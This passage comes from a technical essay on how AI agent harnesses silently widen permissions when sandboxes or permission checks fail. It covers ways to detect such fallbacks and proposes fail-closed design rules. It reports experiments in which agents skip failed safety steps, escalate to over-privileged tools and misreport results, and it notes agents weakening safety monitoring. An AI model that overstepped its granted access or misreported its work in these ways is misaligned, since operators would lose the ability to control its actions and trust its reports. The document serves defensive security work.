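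SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. Under faults it left 95.8% of questions undetermined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new types of fault, wrong answers fell from 61.1% but were still at 24.5%, because some faults satisfied the equation it checked. A harness that makes the decision can act only on the faults its check detects. One that only checked whether its sandbox had started would have missed the empty list that opened the network in Anthropic's sandbox library.

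The result probably carries over to permissions in that a harness that tells the model its sandbox is missing, and lets the model decide whether to continue, relies on the weakest kind of response in the table. The timing is different, though, because SilentGuard can withhold a count after the service returns it, but a harness cannot take back a file that a command has already sent.

### When the safeguard is what fails

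*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing permissions. Each task required a protective step before a sensitive action: backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. The researchers made the protective step fail and recorded whether the agent took the sensitive action anyway.

Agents dropped the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When faults occurred at random instead, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because they encountered those faults less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped it, the agent still completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

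Agents also skipped the protection in a third of the runs where nothing had failed. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped the protection after a failure, but only because it so often ignored it from the start (in 25 of 36 runs). DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs under the same conditions. A test that looked only for changes after a failure would have given the two models the same score.

In these runs, the instructions required the safeguard but no software enforced it, so the effective policy was wider than the requested one from the start. The model's compliance was the only protection, as it is for an operator whose sandbox has silently failed. Ma and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much protection compliance provides, although several of their seven models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones may comply more often.

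In a follow-up experiment, agents continued with unprotected actions in 68 runs even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was not in place. When the harness enforced the requirement, there were no losses of protection in 576 scheduled runs, compared with 97 losses without enforcement. Working enforcement should prevent every loss by design, so its effect on the agents' work is more informative. When the harness only refused the action, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks in which the protective step failed. When the harness also gave guidance on how to meet the requirement another way, the model safely finished 21 of 33.

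In October 2026, OpenAI described two real-world cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Choosing a more powerful tool

A fallback does more harm if the agent tends to use whatever authority it has. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can all complete the task, but three have more privilege than the task needs. The first call to each of the other three fails with a temporary error, while the higher-privilege tools always work.

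Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They give the example of a request to change an employee's manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip those steps.

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents used a powerful tool while they still had an ordinary one left to try. The rate was below 10% for three of the eleven models, including GPT-5.2, and above 30% for six, with a high of 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Agents were more likely to do this after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The measure is lenient because it does not count an agent that escalates after trying each ordinary tool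 once, even though a second attempt would have worked.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using powerful tools unnecessarily. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Parkinson and colleagues tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. This reduced early escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the ordinary tools. In the best result, combining the labels with an instruction to use as little privilege as possible raised the share of scenarios that succeeded without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

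All six tools were available to the agent from the start, so none of these choices changed the effective policy. They are relevant to fallback because a partly broken sandbox also makes commands fail. If the harness allows retries outside the sandbox, the same fault gives the agent both more access and a reason to use it.

### How people handle prompts

Users may be no more reliable than models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It also found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% for users with hundreds of sessions.

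A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve those 93. Measuring attention would require inserting requests that users should refuse and counting how many they approve. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching this way could catch an agent editing the wrong file, but it would rarely reveal a missing sandbox.

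Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. If the sandbox failed and the prompts returned, a user would see roughly six times as many as with the sandbox working, though some might respond by turning on automatic approval. Fewer people would probably see that increase now that Claude Code has moved to auto mode.

### Laboratory rates and everyday use

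In the experiments, researchers break a tool deliberately, so they know when the fault occurred and what the agent should have done. But they also choose how often faults occur, and no user is present to intervene. Anthropic's usage figures describe real habits, but they do not show which approvals were mistakes or whether a safeguard was missing at the time.

SilentGuard's benefit depends heavily on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of requests meet a fault, 24.6% of an unguarded agent's answers are wrong, compared with 3.3% with SilentGuard. If only one request in a thousand met a fault, SilentGuard would prevent less than one wrong answer per thousand requests.

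The lower frequency may be more realistic for ordinary data errors. But a missing sandbox affects every run on the same machine until someone fixes it, so an experiment in which the safeguard fails every time is a fair model of daily use on that machine. It is uncertain how many such machines there are. None of these studies removed a sandbox during real work to see whether the agent or the user noticed.

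### Approvals that change the rules

When a user answers "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that can affect later prompts. Some people use a plugin or a phone app to answer prompts while they are away from the keyboard. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that a reply sent this way could approve a command and also change the stored rules, including by removing a deny rule.

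A review of the code of 70 tools that relay prompts to a phone, web page or chat found that 37 passed back only a decision, and 25 let the person answering choose among rule changes that the harness or the relay had proposed. Five, among them Anthropic's Remote Control, passed on rule changes written at the remote end, including removals of deny rules. The code of the other three was inconclusive.

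Most of the other agent systems that Fei and colleagues studied were also designed in a way that could let another party lift the operator's restrictions. Few plugins seem to use this ability, since only 2 of the 2,227 the researchers collected from marketplaces sent rule changes. The survey measured how many tools could pass on such a change, but not how often anyone has misused one.

A rule change attached to someone else's reply can widen the effective policy without the operator's approval. For example, the operator may have trusted a colleague to approve a test run without meaning to let that colleague decide which files the agent can read next month.

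Claude Code stores each rule as plain text with no record of who wrote it, so when a plugin removes a deny rule, the change looks like the operator's own edit. Comparing the settings with an earlier copy would show that the rule was gone, but not who had removed it. Uninstalling the plugin would not restore the rule.

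## Detecting that a fallback has happened

An operator usually can't tell from an agent's work that a safeguard is gone, because the work looks the same as before. Suppose a company runs Claude Code every night on a Linux build server to update its software libraries, with the sandbox turned on. An administrator then upgrades the server, which removes bubblewrap, the package the sandbox uses to isolate files. Nobody has configured Claude Code to stop when the sandbox is unavailable, so it runs every command with the build account's full access. The jobs keep passing, and any warning goes into a build log that nobody reads.

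The operator could look for the fault in the configuration, in the harness's report of its own policy, in what a command can do, or in records outside the machine. Each gives stronger evidence than the one before, but the stronger methods miss some faults that the weaker ones find.

### Reading the configuration

The easiest method is to compare the settings with what the operator intended. Apache Magpie, a framework whose agents handle unpublished vulnerability reports, automates this with *sandbox-lint*. The tool compares a project's Claude Code settings with an approved copy and fails the build if they differ. Both files must also meet some fixed requirements, for example that the sandbox is on and that commands can't read credential folders, so nobody can get around these requirements by weakening both files at once. The drawback is that every legitimate change means editing two files.

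OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes an audit that looks for inconsistent settings. It warns if someone has configured a sandbox container but left the sandbox off, or if an agent's own profile overrides a strict global one. It also flags deny entries that use a pattern in a setting where OpenClaw matches only exact names, since those entries block nothing. OpenClaw's *fix* for several security problems added a warning about the fallback described earlier, in which OpenClaw ran commands on the host that were meant for the sandbox.

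None of this would help with the build server, because its settings file is the same on Wednesday as it was on Monday. Apache Magpie also acknowledges that its checker misses changes that a maintainer makes locally during a run.

### Asking the harness

A harness combines settings from several files, so the resulting policy is better evidence of whether a fallback has happened than any one file. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, the `sandbox explain` command prints the effective sandbox mode, whether the session is currently sandboxed, and whether the tool restrictions came from the agent's settings, the global settings or a default. It also lists the settings to change if the result is wrong.

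Claude Code spreads the same information over several screens. `/status` lists the settings files it loaded, although Anthropic notes that it doesn't show which file supplied each value. `/permissions` shows the rules in effect, and `/sandbox` shows the resolved sandbox settings. If a required package is missing, `/sandbox` shows only the list of dependencies. An engineer who ran it in a new session on the build server would see the fault at once, but nobody has a reason to do that while the jobs pass. Claude Code checks for the packages only at startup, so a session that began before the upgrade would still show the old result.

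Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a status line that reads "sandbox" or "NO SANDBOX". This works for someone at a terminal, but not for a nightly job that no one is watching.

A company with many machines can compare them centrally. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes an optional log entry containing a fingerprint of the administrator's settings. Machines with the same policy have the same fingerprint, so one with an outdated policy would stand out. The build server's fingerprint would still match, because the upgrade changed what the machine could enforce, not its policy.

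The settings a harness reports can also differ from the ones it enforces. In the sandbox-runtime flaw described earlier, an operator who checked the resolved settings would presumably have seen the intended empty list of allowed domains, even though the network was open.

### Testing the boundary

In a boundary test, the agent tries something harmless that the policy forbids. One check Anthropic suggests is asking Claude to create an empty file in the user's home directory, which should fail under the default settings. The user has to ask Claude to run the command, because commands typed at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry outside the sandbox, the user should decline.

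On the build server, this test would catch the missing package on the first night if something checks the result. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* shows how to automate it. The project runs Claude Code inside bubblewrap and applies 18 fixed checks to the live process. Some confirm that the process can't access credentials, and others use information from the operating system to check whether it has lost its special privileges. One looks for an environment variable that marks the process as having gone through the sandbox. Other software could also set this variable, so it would be weak evidence alone. If any check fails, the command returns an error, which a build server can use to stop the job.

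A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Creating the file fails if the disk is full, and a forbidden connection fails if the address is down. Pairing each forbidden action with a similar one that should work, such as creating a file in the project folder, helps catch these cases. If both fail, the test is inconclusive.

Each test covers one kind of access. The file test would not have found the empty-list flaw, and no shell command can test Claude Code's file tools or hooks, because those run outside the sandbox.

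When the test runs also matters. Using the earlier invented loss of $200 a night, a fault could cost $1,400 before a weekly test caught it, whereas a test before each job would catch it before the first loss.

### The agent's own statement

Asking the agent whether it is sandboxed is much less reliable than having it run a test. The model may have only its instructions and the settings file to go on, and on the build server both could still describe a sandbox after a fallback. A "yes" is therefore very weak evidence of a sandbox, though a "no" is a good reason to run the test, which takes little effort.

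An agent may also misreport the result of a test. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes gave users values that the tools' output did not support. Monitoring software should read the test's output directly and ignore the model's summary.

### Watching from outside

A firewall, a company proxy or a code-hosting service can keep records that an agent on the build server can't alter. Network records also cover connections made by hooks and file tools. If the nightly job should contact only one package server and the firewall records a connection to an unknown address, something is wrong, even if the harness reports no problem.

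But these records show only what the agent did, which may be less than it was able to do. As long as the build jobs contact only the usual package server, the firewall log looks normal, even if the agent has been able to reach any address for months. The log also doesn't show which private files a command read.

The operator can make outside records more informative by having each job try to contact a server that the company owns but the policy forbids. Any visit in that server's log would prove that the network restriction had failed. An empty log is weaker evidence that the restriction held, because the job may never have tried to connect.

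Monitoring an agent can widen its access. Anthropic lets operators replace the built-in proxy in Claude Code's sandbox with their own, for instance to log traffic, but Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied domains then stop applying to that traffic. An operator who wants both the logging and the lists can keep the built-in proxy and have it forward connections to a company proxy, so that Claude Code applies its lists first.

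The methods find different faults:

| Fault | Read the configuration | Ask the harness | Test the boundary | Watch from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sandbox package, as on the build server | Misses it | Finds it in a new session | Finds it | Only if the agent uses the access |
| Sandbox configured but switched off | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Only if the agent uses the access |
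| Empty domain list that opens the network | Misses it | Probably misses it | Finds it if the test uses the network | Only if the agent uses the access |
| Broad approval saved months ago | Finds it | Finds it | Only if the test tries that command | Only if the agent uses the access |
| Hook that contacts an unapproved server | Finds the hook, perhaps not the contact | Finds the hook, perhaps not the contact | Misses it | Finds it |

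### False alarms

A successful write to the home directory is expected if someone has deliberately made that directory writable. It can also mean the sandbox blocked the command and Claude Code retried it outside the sandbox without asking. In that case the sandbox works, but the operator still doesn't have the boundary they wanted. With detailed logging on, Anthropic records any request to run a command outside the sandbox, so the operator can distinguish this retry from a missing package.

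People also mistake a working sandbox for a broken tool. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists errors that the sandbox causes but that look like unrelated bugs, such as "address already in use" or a failure to connect to Docker. An engineer who doesn't recognise the cause might turn off the whole sandbox to get rid of the error.

If a company runs 100 jobs a day and glitches make the test wrongly fail once in 500 runs, it will get 73 false alarms a year, enough for people to start ignoring them. The server can prevent most of these by repeating a failed test once while the job waits. A missing package will make both attempts fail, but glitches, if they are independent, will do so only once in 250,000 jobs, or about once in seven years.

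OpenClaw lets operators hide warnings from the audit's main list when the warnings are correct but describe a risk the operator has accepted. The audit still includes them in its machine-readable output, and it always shows a notice that the results are filtered. If an engineer copied a test machine's settings to a live server, including the ones that hide warnings, the notice would at least give the next reader a reason to look.

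### What a useful log entry contains

Once a check has found a difference, somebody has to be able to act on it. For the build server, a good entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested policy | Sandbox on, writes only to the project, network access only to the package server |
| Effective policy | No sandbox, full access of the build account |
| Cause | bubblewrap missing since Tuesday's upgrade |
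| Deciding settings file | None; the product's default allowed the job to continue |
| Person notified | Build engineer on call, 02:04 |
| End | Job stopped at 02:04; no new jobs until the package is back |

The TLS fallback signal supplied a small part of this information by indicating to the server that an earlier attempt had failed. The last two fields are easy to leave out, but a warning can sit unread for months if no person is named, and a temporary exception can become permanent if no end is set.

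Current products record some of these fields. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex logs the approval policy and sandbox mode once per session, and records for each tool call whether the configuration or the user decided it. Claude Code logs each change of approval mode, with the old mode, the new one and usually the trigger. For automatic decisions, though, its log gives the source only as "config", which could mean the project's settings, an administrator's policy, the approval mode or a "don't ask again" choice the user made months ago. ai-tool-guard's *Decision records* describes a more useful format, which includes the reason for a decision and the rules that matched.

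The cause is worth recording even when the harness refuses an action. Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, distinguishes in its log between a call that the classifier blocked and one that was denied because the check was "unavailable". Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, so an operator could have mistaken an outage for a user's decision.

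Claude Code only sends these events, so the operator's own monitoring system has to generate any alerts. The log also needs testing. A user reported on GitHub that version 2.1.42 never sent permission-decision events in headless mode. The user rated the impact low because another event carried the same information for completed calls. But Claude Code doesn't send that event for calls it refuses, so refused calls would have been missing from the log. Anthropic's current documentation describes decision events for headless runs too.

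### Failure drills and code searches

In a failure drill, the operator removes a safeguard in a test environment with no real credentials to see what happens. For the build server, that means copying the server, removing bubblewrap from the copy and running the nightly job there. The drill succeeds only if the job stops and the message reaches the engineer on call. If the company had run this drill before the upgrade, it would have learned that the job keeps running without bubblewrap.

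One drill isn't enough, because a safeguard can fail in several ways. The Ubuntu and container problems showed that a sandbox can be installed but unable to start properly, and the harness may respond to that differently than to a missing package. Upgrades are a natural time to repeat the drill. Apache Magpie pins the versions of its sandbox packages on Linux and by default waits seven days before adopting a new release, so each upgrade is deliberate.

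*Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026) describes a fault in gptme, an open-source agent, that a drill could have found. Code editors can connect to gptme and approve or refuse its tool calls. Three separate error handlers approved the call if the permission request failed, whether from a timeout, a malformed reply or a lost connection. An automated test covered this situation, but it expected approval, so it passed because of the bug. The fix changed the handlers to refuse the call and the test to expect a refusal.

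Bob recommends stopping the permission server while an agent is running, and searching the code for error handlers that return approval and for log messages such as "auto-allow". This test should stop a server that the operator has configured, because gptme still allows everything when no permission server is configured. Deleting the configuration is a separate test and may well have a different result.

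A code search is quick, but it finds only familiar patterns. It would probably miss both STORM's topic check, which approves anything that doesn't begin with "No", and the payment limit that let NaN through, because neither mistake involved an error handler.

### Reviewing stored approvals

Accumulated approvals need their own regular review because comparing the requested and effective policies doesn't reveal them. They are easy to overlook in Claude Code, which saves a rule in a local settings file when a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command. Claude Code normally keeps that file out of the project's shared history, so even colleagues who review every change to the project won't see the rule.

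Approvals for network addresses can apply more widely than the user expects. Claude Code normally saves them for one project. But if an administrator has locked the sandbox settings so that a project can't loosen them, Claude Code saves the approval in the user's own settings, where it applies to every project. A reviewer has to check both the project and user settings files when the sandbox settings are locked this way.

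The reviewer needs an earlier copy of the settings file to compare with the current one. Claude Code can run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file, and an operator could use this to save dated copies somewhere the agent can't write. For each new rule, the reviewer can ask whether anyone still needs it and whether it would be safe without the sandbox. On the build server, where the package installer has been unconfined since Tuesday, a review might reveal a rule that approves all of the installer's commands, but it would not reveal that bubblewrap was missing.

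## Design rules for agent permissions, and the objections to them

By the time an operator detects a fallback, the agent may have had extra access for months, so it is better to build harnesses that don't widen access when something fails. Much of the advice on how to do that comes from TLS, but some of it doesn't apply to agents, which differ in several ways from a browser connecting to a server.

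### How far the TLS comparison holds

TLS needed the fallback signal because the browser and the server, which usually have different owners, each had information the other lacked. An agent harness has both facts it needs, because it has read the setting that enables a sandbox and has just failed to start one. It can compare them without a new protocol, so a silent fallback in an agent is less excusable than the browser retries were and easier to fix.

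But a single machine has no second party to catch a harness that wrongly reports a working sandbox. In TLS, the server can refuse a suspicious connection whatever the browser does. An operator can add a second party by keeping credentials in a service outside the machine that releases them only after a boundary test has passed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions and making agents prove that they run unmodified code. That proof wouldn't reveal a missing sandbox, because the same code runs with or without one. The service would also need the result of the boundary test.

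TLS versions also have a clear order. Newer is better for practically everyone, so two programs can safely agree to use the newest version they both support. Agent permissions are only partly ordered, so there is not always a single strongest safeguard for a harness to choose. The operator therefore has to name acceptable substitutes beforehand, and the harness should treat anything else as a failure.

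The largest difference from TLS is that an agent may itself seek wider access, as the experiments with powerful tools showed. In TLS, both ends of the connection prefer good encryption, and the attacker sits between them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". It distinguishes actions that nobody instructed from actions caused by prompt injection, which it counts as instructed. This distinction helps investigators after an incident, but a harness can't make it when a request arrives. The harness doesn't need to, because it should refuse anything outside the requested policy in either case.

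An agent can work for hours after its harness has checked the permissions, whereas a TLS connection is often over in seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

Most of what carries over from TLS is advice about checks and old options. A weakened mode must not control the check meant to detect it, a program that falls back should be able to identify the reason, and an option that almost nobody uses can still endanger everyone. The eight rules below draw on that advice and on the failures in agent products.

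### Missing, empty and unreadable settings deny

In Anthropic's sandbox library, an empty list of allowed domains allowed access to the whole network. A headless Claude Code run usually skips a settings file it can't parse, including any deny rules in it. In both cases the software allowed more when information was missing. Under this rule, a permission exists only if someone wrote it down and the harness could read it. Preferences such as a colour scheme can keep their defaults.

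Unreadable files are the hardest case because the harness can't determine which rules are missing. If the broken file blocked access to a payment system, an allow rule in another file may now permit it. The safe response is to suspend the allow rules, as Claude Code does when it can't carry all of a cloud session's restrictions to a new machine.

Claude Code also applies the rule, almost completely, to network addresses. In the entry `::1:443`, `443` could be part of the address or a port number. In a deny list, Claude Code blocks both readings. In an allow list, it never allows more than the user wrote, and it may drop the entry. But a deny entry with no valid reading blocks nothing, so a user who mistypes an address may wrongly believe it is blocked. It would be better for Claude Code to stop with an error.

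The drawback is that writing permissions down takes work. Models can help, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose model-written rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Each missed constraint leaves an opening that nobody notices if the harness allows everything the rules don't forbid. If the model wrote grants instead and missed just as many, tasks would stop and people would complain.

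Restrictions can also disappear when people switch products. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex now ships an importer for Claude Code's settings. The same rule may mean different things in different harnesses, so an importer that can't translate a restriction should also leave out the permissions that restriction limited.

### A requested safeguard runs, or the job stops

In Claude Code, one setting turns the sandbox on and another makes it a fatal error if the sandbox fails. An operator who knows only about the first believes the sandbox is required when it is only preferred. A single setting with three values (off, use if available, required) would be clearer. "Use if available" would give people without a firm policy the kind of opportunistic protection that Dukhovni defended for email. OpenClaw already stops when someone explicitly requests a sandbox and none is available.

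Missed runs are only part of the harm from requiring a sandbox, and usually a small part by the earlier comparison. The requirement also blocks legitimate tools such as Docker. Anthropic says that most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an address the operator has allowed, because they ignore the proxy that sandboxed traffic has to use. The error looks like an ordinary network fault, and a developer who has spent an hour on it may well turn the sandbox off permanently.

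This is the most serious practical objection to failing closed, and Anthropic's figures on how often experienced users turn on full automatic approval make it plausible. Nobody seems to have measured whether strict failure protects more people than it drives away. The error message probably makes a large difference. If it names the missing package or the blocked address, the quickest way to resume work is to fix that one problem. Claude Code names the address when its sandbox blocks a connection. If the message mentions only how to turn the protection off, people are more likely to do that.

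A sandbox that always runs can still create false confidence, which is why Pi's developers don't include one. Making a sandbox compulsory may strengthen their objection, because an administrator who has seen Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox could easily conclude that everything the agent does happens inside it. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, which also covers the file tools, hooks and local tool servers that the sandbox doesn't. For teams that can't do this, the agent should at least display at startup a list of what the sandbox doesn't cover, rather than leaving it to a manual.

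### The case for a visible fallback

Suppose a developer is working on her own laptop and the sandbox blocks a Docker command the agent needs. Claude Code shows a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and she reads the command and approves it. If the harness refused instead, she could run the same command with the same access in another terminal. Anthropic recommends doing this for some blocked git commands when the operator has disabled retries. Refusing the Docker command would add little protection, and it would give her a reason to disable the sandbox for every other command too.

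Her consent also changes the requested policy to include the command, so running it creates no excess authority. Chrome's warning before unencrypted pages works the same way. A rule against all fallback would forbid both, and would probably leave people less safe.

The argument is good, but it depends on her understanding what she approves. She chooses the commands she types herself, but when the agent proposes running a script in the project folder, it may also have written that script, so she can infer little from the familiar name in the prompt about what will happen. If the whole sandbox is broken, she will see such a prompt for nearly every command and is unlikely to read them all closely.

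A visible fallback is reasonable when a person is present, the exposed files and accounts are theirs to risk, and the prompt states both the cause and the consequence, such as "Docker will run with access to all your files." Each approval should cover one command, unless the sandbox can't start at all. In that case, one clear question at the start of the session is better than many vague ones during it, and that approval should expire when the session ends.

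None of this works on a build server, where nobody is present to consent. It also fails when an employee's approval would expose a company's customer records, because the employee may lack the authority to accept that risk. Tasks that involve text written by strangers need more caution, since the text may have led the agent to ask for the permission.

### A less trusted source may tighten the policy, not loosen it

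A downloaded project could once undo a user's strict sandbox mode in Claude Code, because project settings normally take precedence. Precedence is the wrong way to combine permissions. A harness can instead calculate the effective policy as

*E* = *G* \ (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Dₙ*)

where *G* is the set of actions that the operator or administrator has granted, and each *D* is the set that one source denies. Adding another source can only shrink *E*. If a project has no settings file, its *D* is empty and nothing changes. If the operator's own grants are missing, *G* is empty and the harness permits nothing. An unreadable file leaves its *D* unknown, so the harness should treat *G* as empty until someone repairs the file.

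Claude Code handles some settings this way. Any settings file can add to the list of credentials that sandboxed commands may not read, and no file can remove an entry that another one added. A project can't switch off the sandbox's file restrictions either. But Claude Code merges some lists that widen access, so a developer can add readable folders to an administrator's policy unless the administrator has locked the list. Administrators can't lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can extend it in their own settings even where the administrator requires the sandbox.

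A company's sandbox requirement burdens teams because a project that needs Docker can't include its own exception. An administrator has to add it centrally, or each developer has to add it by hand. In a company with hundreds of projects, requests for exceptions could take days to clear.

Tightening permissions can also cause harm. A malicious project could deny the agent a virus scanner but leave uploads allowed. The agent might then upload files without scanning them, much as some agents skipped a failed protective step in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The operator's policy therefore has to permit uploads only after a successful scan, rather than permit scans and uploads separately. Denying the scanner then blocks uploads too.

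### The model cannot authorize its own exception

An agent can usefully report that it needs more access, but the decision to grant it has to come from a person, a rule written beforehand or a check that the agent can't influence. The agent also must not be able to edit the files that define its permissions, because it could then grant itself more access.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings files, hook folders and shell startup files, even if the user has added an allow rule for the same location. Anthropic warns that if the sandbox's file restrictions are off, a command could rewrite the user's settings and give itself more access on the next run. A sandbox that fails to start presumably carries the same risk, so a single fallback could leave wider permissions in place even after someone repairs the sandbox.

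Protecting these files sometimes gets in the user's way. On Linux, the sandbox stops a command from creating a settings file by putting an empty, read-only file in its place while the command runs. If the session is killed before cleanup, the empty file stays, and the user's later "don't ask again" choices don't save. The user then sees more permission prompts, but the agent doesn't gain any access.

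It is less clear whether a second model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, should be allowed to grant the exception. Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, since text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the model guarding it. Separating the classifier from the agent's conversation reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. A classifier seems acceptable for choosing among actions the operator has already permitted, but much less acceptable for permitting new ones. An operator who agrees can add the ask rule for retries described earlier.

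An agent that needs approval at midnight may do nothing until morning, and companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to avoid that delay. In November, Anthropic moved away from requiring approval when it let Claude Code turn on model-written mods without asking the user.

### Exceptions are narrow, recorded and temporary

Every exception should specify the action it covers, the person who allowed it and the time it ends. Otherwise permissions mostly grow, as Wang and colleagues found.

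Claude Code now has one kind of exception that expires automatically. In auto mode, the model can list the extra network addresses that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those addresses, and only while it runs. Claude Code adds nothing to the saved settings. The list can't override a denied address, and Claude Code refuses it entirely if the operator has locked the allowed addresses. The drawback is that the next command needs its own list and another review.

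A short exception in the settings file can permit a lot. Giving sandboxed commands access to Docker's control socket takes one line, but Anthropic warns that it effectively opens the whole machine. Allowing `github.com` could let a program send private data out through that site. If a tool needs one more folder, granting access to that folder is much safer than running the tool outside the sandbox.

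The same applies to credentials. In a post on agent identity, NIST writes that companies can already issue tightly limited tokens, but that broad permissions tied to a person's or program's role are still in use. An agent whose token carries those broad permissions can do everything the role allows.

Expiry can also cause failures. If a build server's exception expires at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the job stops, and an annoyed engineer may renew the exception for ten years. A warning a week earlier and an expiry time during working hours would prevent most of these problems.

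### Sub-agents never exceed their parent

OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions could once start unsandboxed child sessions. A harness prevents this by checking each action a child takes against the parent's current limits as well as its own. Checking only when the child starts isn't enough, because an operator may restrict the parent while the child is running.

Claude Code's sub-agents run in the same process as the parent and use the same sandbox configuration. But according to Anthropic, each background session runs in its own process and has a sandbox only if its own settings turn one on. A team that uses both sub-agents and background sessions should test them separately.

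This rule can lead operators to expand the permissions of agents that read untrusted input. Suppose an agent that sorts bug reports sometimes asks a second agent to deploy an urgent fix. If the second agent can't use permissions the first one lacks, the operator may give the first one deployment rights. An agent that reads strangers' messages can then change the live product.

A better design runs the deployment agent as a separate service with its own identity. The bug-sorting agent can submit a request but can't pass on commands, and the service checks the request against the operator's policy. There is still a risk of a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges tricks a more powerful agent into acting for them. The service should therefore accept only a few fixed kinds of request, and a person should probably approve each deployment.

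### Test what happens when a safeguard fails

A harness can pass every ordinary test and still fail open. One of gptme's automated tests even required the wrong result. A useful test removes a safeguard, makes it time out or gives it invalid input, then checks that the forbidden action didn't happen. Checking for an error message is weaker, because a program can print an error and run the command anyway.

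The claude-sandbox project, which checks the live process, comes closest to doing this routinely. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but that AI systems do so only where an unintended action couldn't harm a critical system.

Six safeguards that can each fail in four ways produce 24 single failures to test but 240 combinations of two, and few teams will test them all. Weng and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the time would be better spent on other work, although they don't cover optional safeguards or outages. Teams could sensibly start with the safeguards that the operator has deliberately turned on, then test pairs that could fail for the same reason, such as two checks that use the same model service.

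### Measure, announce and remove old permissive modes

When POODLE became public, nearly every popular HTTPS site still accepted SSL 3.0, although hardly any connections used it. Until someone measures how much an old mode matters, its supporters can always say that removing it would break something. Microsoft's move from logging the use of NTLMv1 credentials to blocking it is a good model.

Agent developers could do the same. A new version would keep the permissive behaviour for a month but report each job that the stricter behaviour would stop. The developer would then announce a date for the change, switch the default, and eventually delete the old code. The developer's data will be incomplete because some companies turn off usage reporting, and those companies may have the most unusual systems. Showing the report to the operator on the affected machine would partly solve this.

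Google's fix for Gemini CLI shows why the notice matters, because the fix could silently break existing jobs. People who find a job broken and have little time to fix it will look for whichever setting makes it run again.

When a flaw is serious, there may not be a month for measurement. Scanning for exposed PraisonAI servers began within hours of the advisory. In such cases the strict default has to come first, with an error that is hard to miss. If some jobs can't stop, each needs its own exception with an expiry date. The announcement also needs to reach the people affected, who may miss one line in a long changelog.

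### What official guidance covers

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance in May 2026 for organisations that build, buy or run agents. It supports most of these rules in general terms:

| Rule | Closest advice in the guidance | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings deny | Make configurations fail-safe by default | Empty or unreadable settings |
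| A requested safeguard runs, or the job stops | Agents stop and consult a person in uncertain situations | A sandbox or policy check that can't start |
| Less trusted sources only tighten | Set constraints that agents can't override | Conflicts between settings files |
| The model can't authorize its own exception | Agents may not change their own privileges | Whether a second model may approve |
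| Exceptions are narrow, recorded and temporary | Limit and record delegation, and let it expire | Approvals that a person has saved |
| Sub-agents never exceed their parent | Limit privileges for each sub-task | Changes to the parent's limits during a task |
| Test failure paths | Use red teams and deliberately cause faults | Which safeguards to remove in a test |
| Remove old permissive modes | Reduce an agent's autonomy after failures | How to retire an old mode |

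The gap in the second row matters most. The agencies want uncertain agents to stop, but an agent whose sandbox is missing has no reason to be uncertain, because its commands work. The harness detects the failure, so it should be responsible for stopping.

In the same list, the agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. The subset test rules out reading this as permission to continue without a requested sandbox, as a developer might, because an agent that keeps running commands after losing the sandbox has gained access rather than lost functions.

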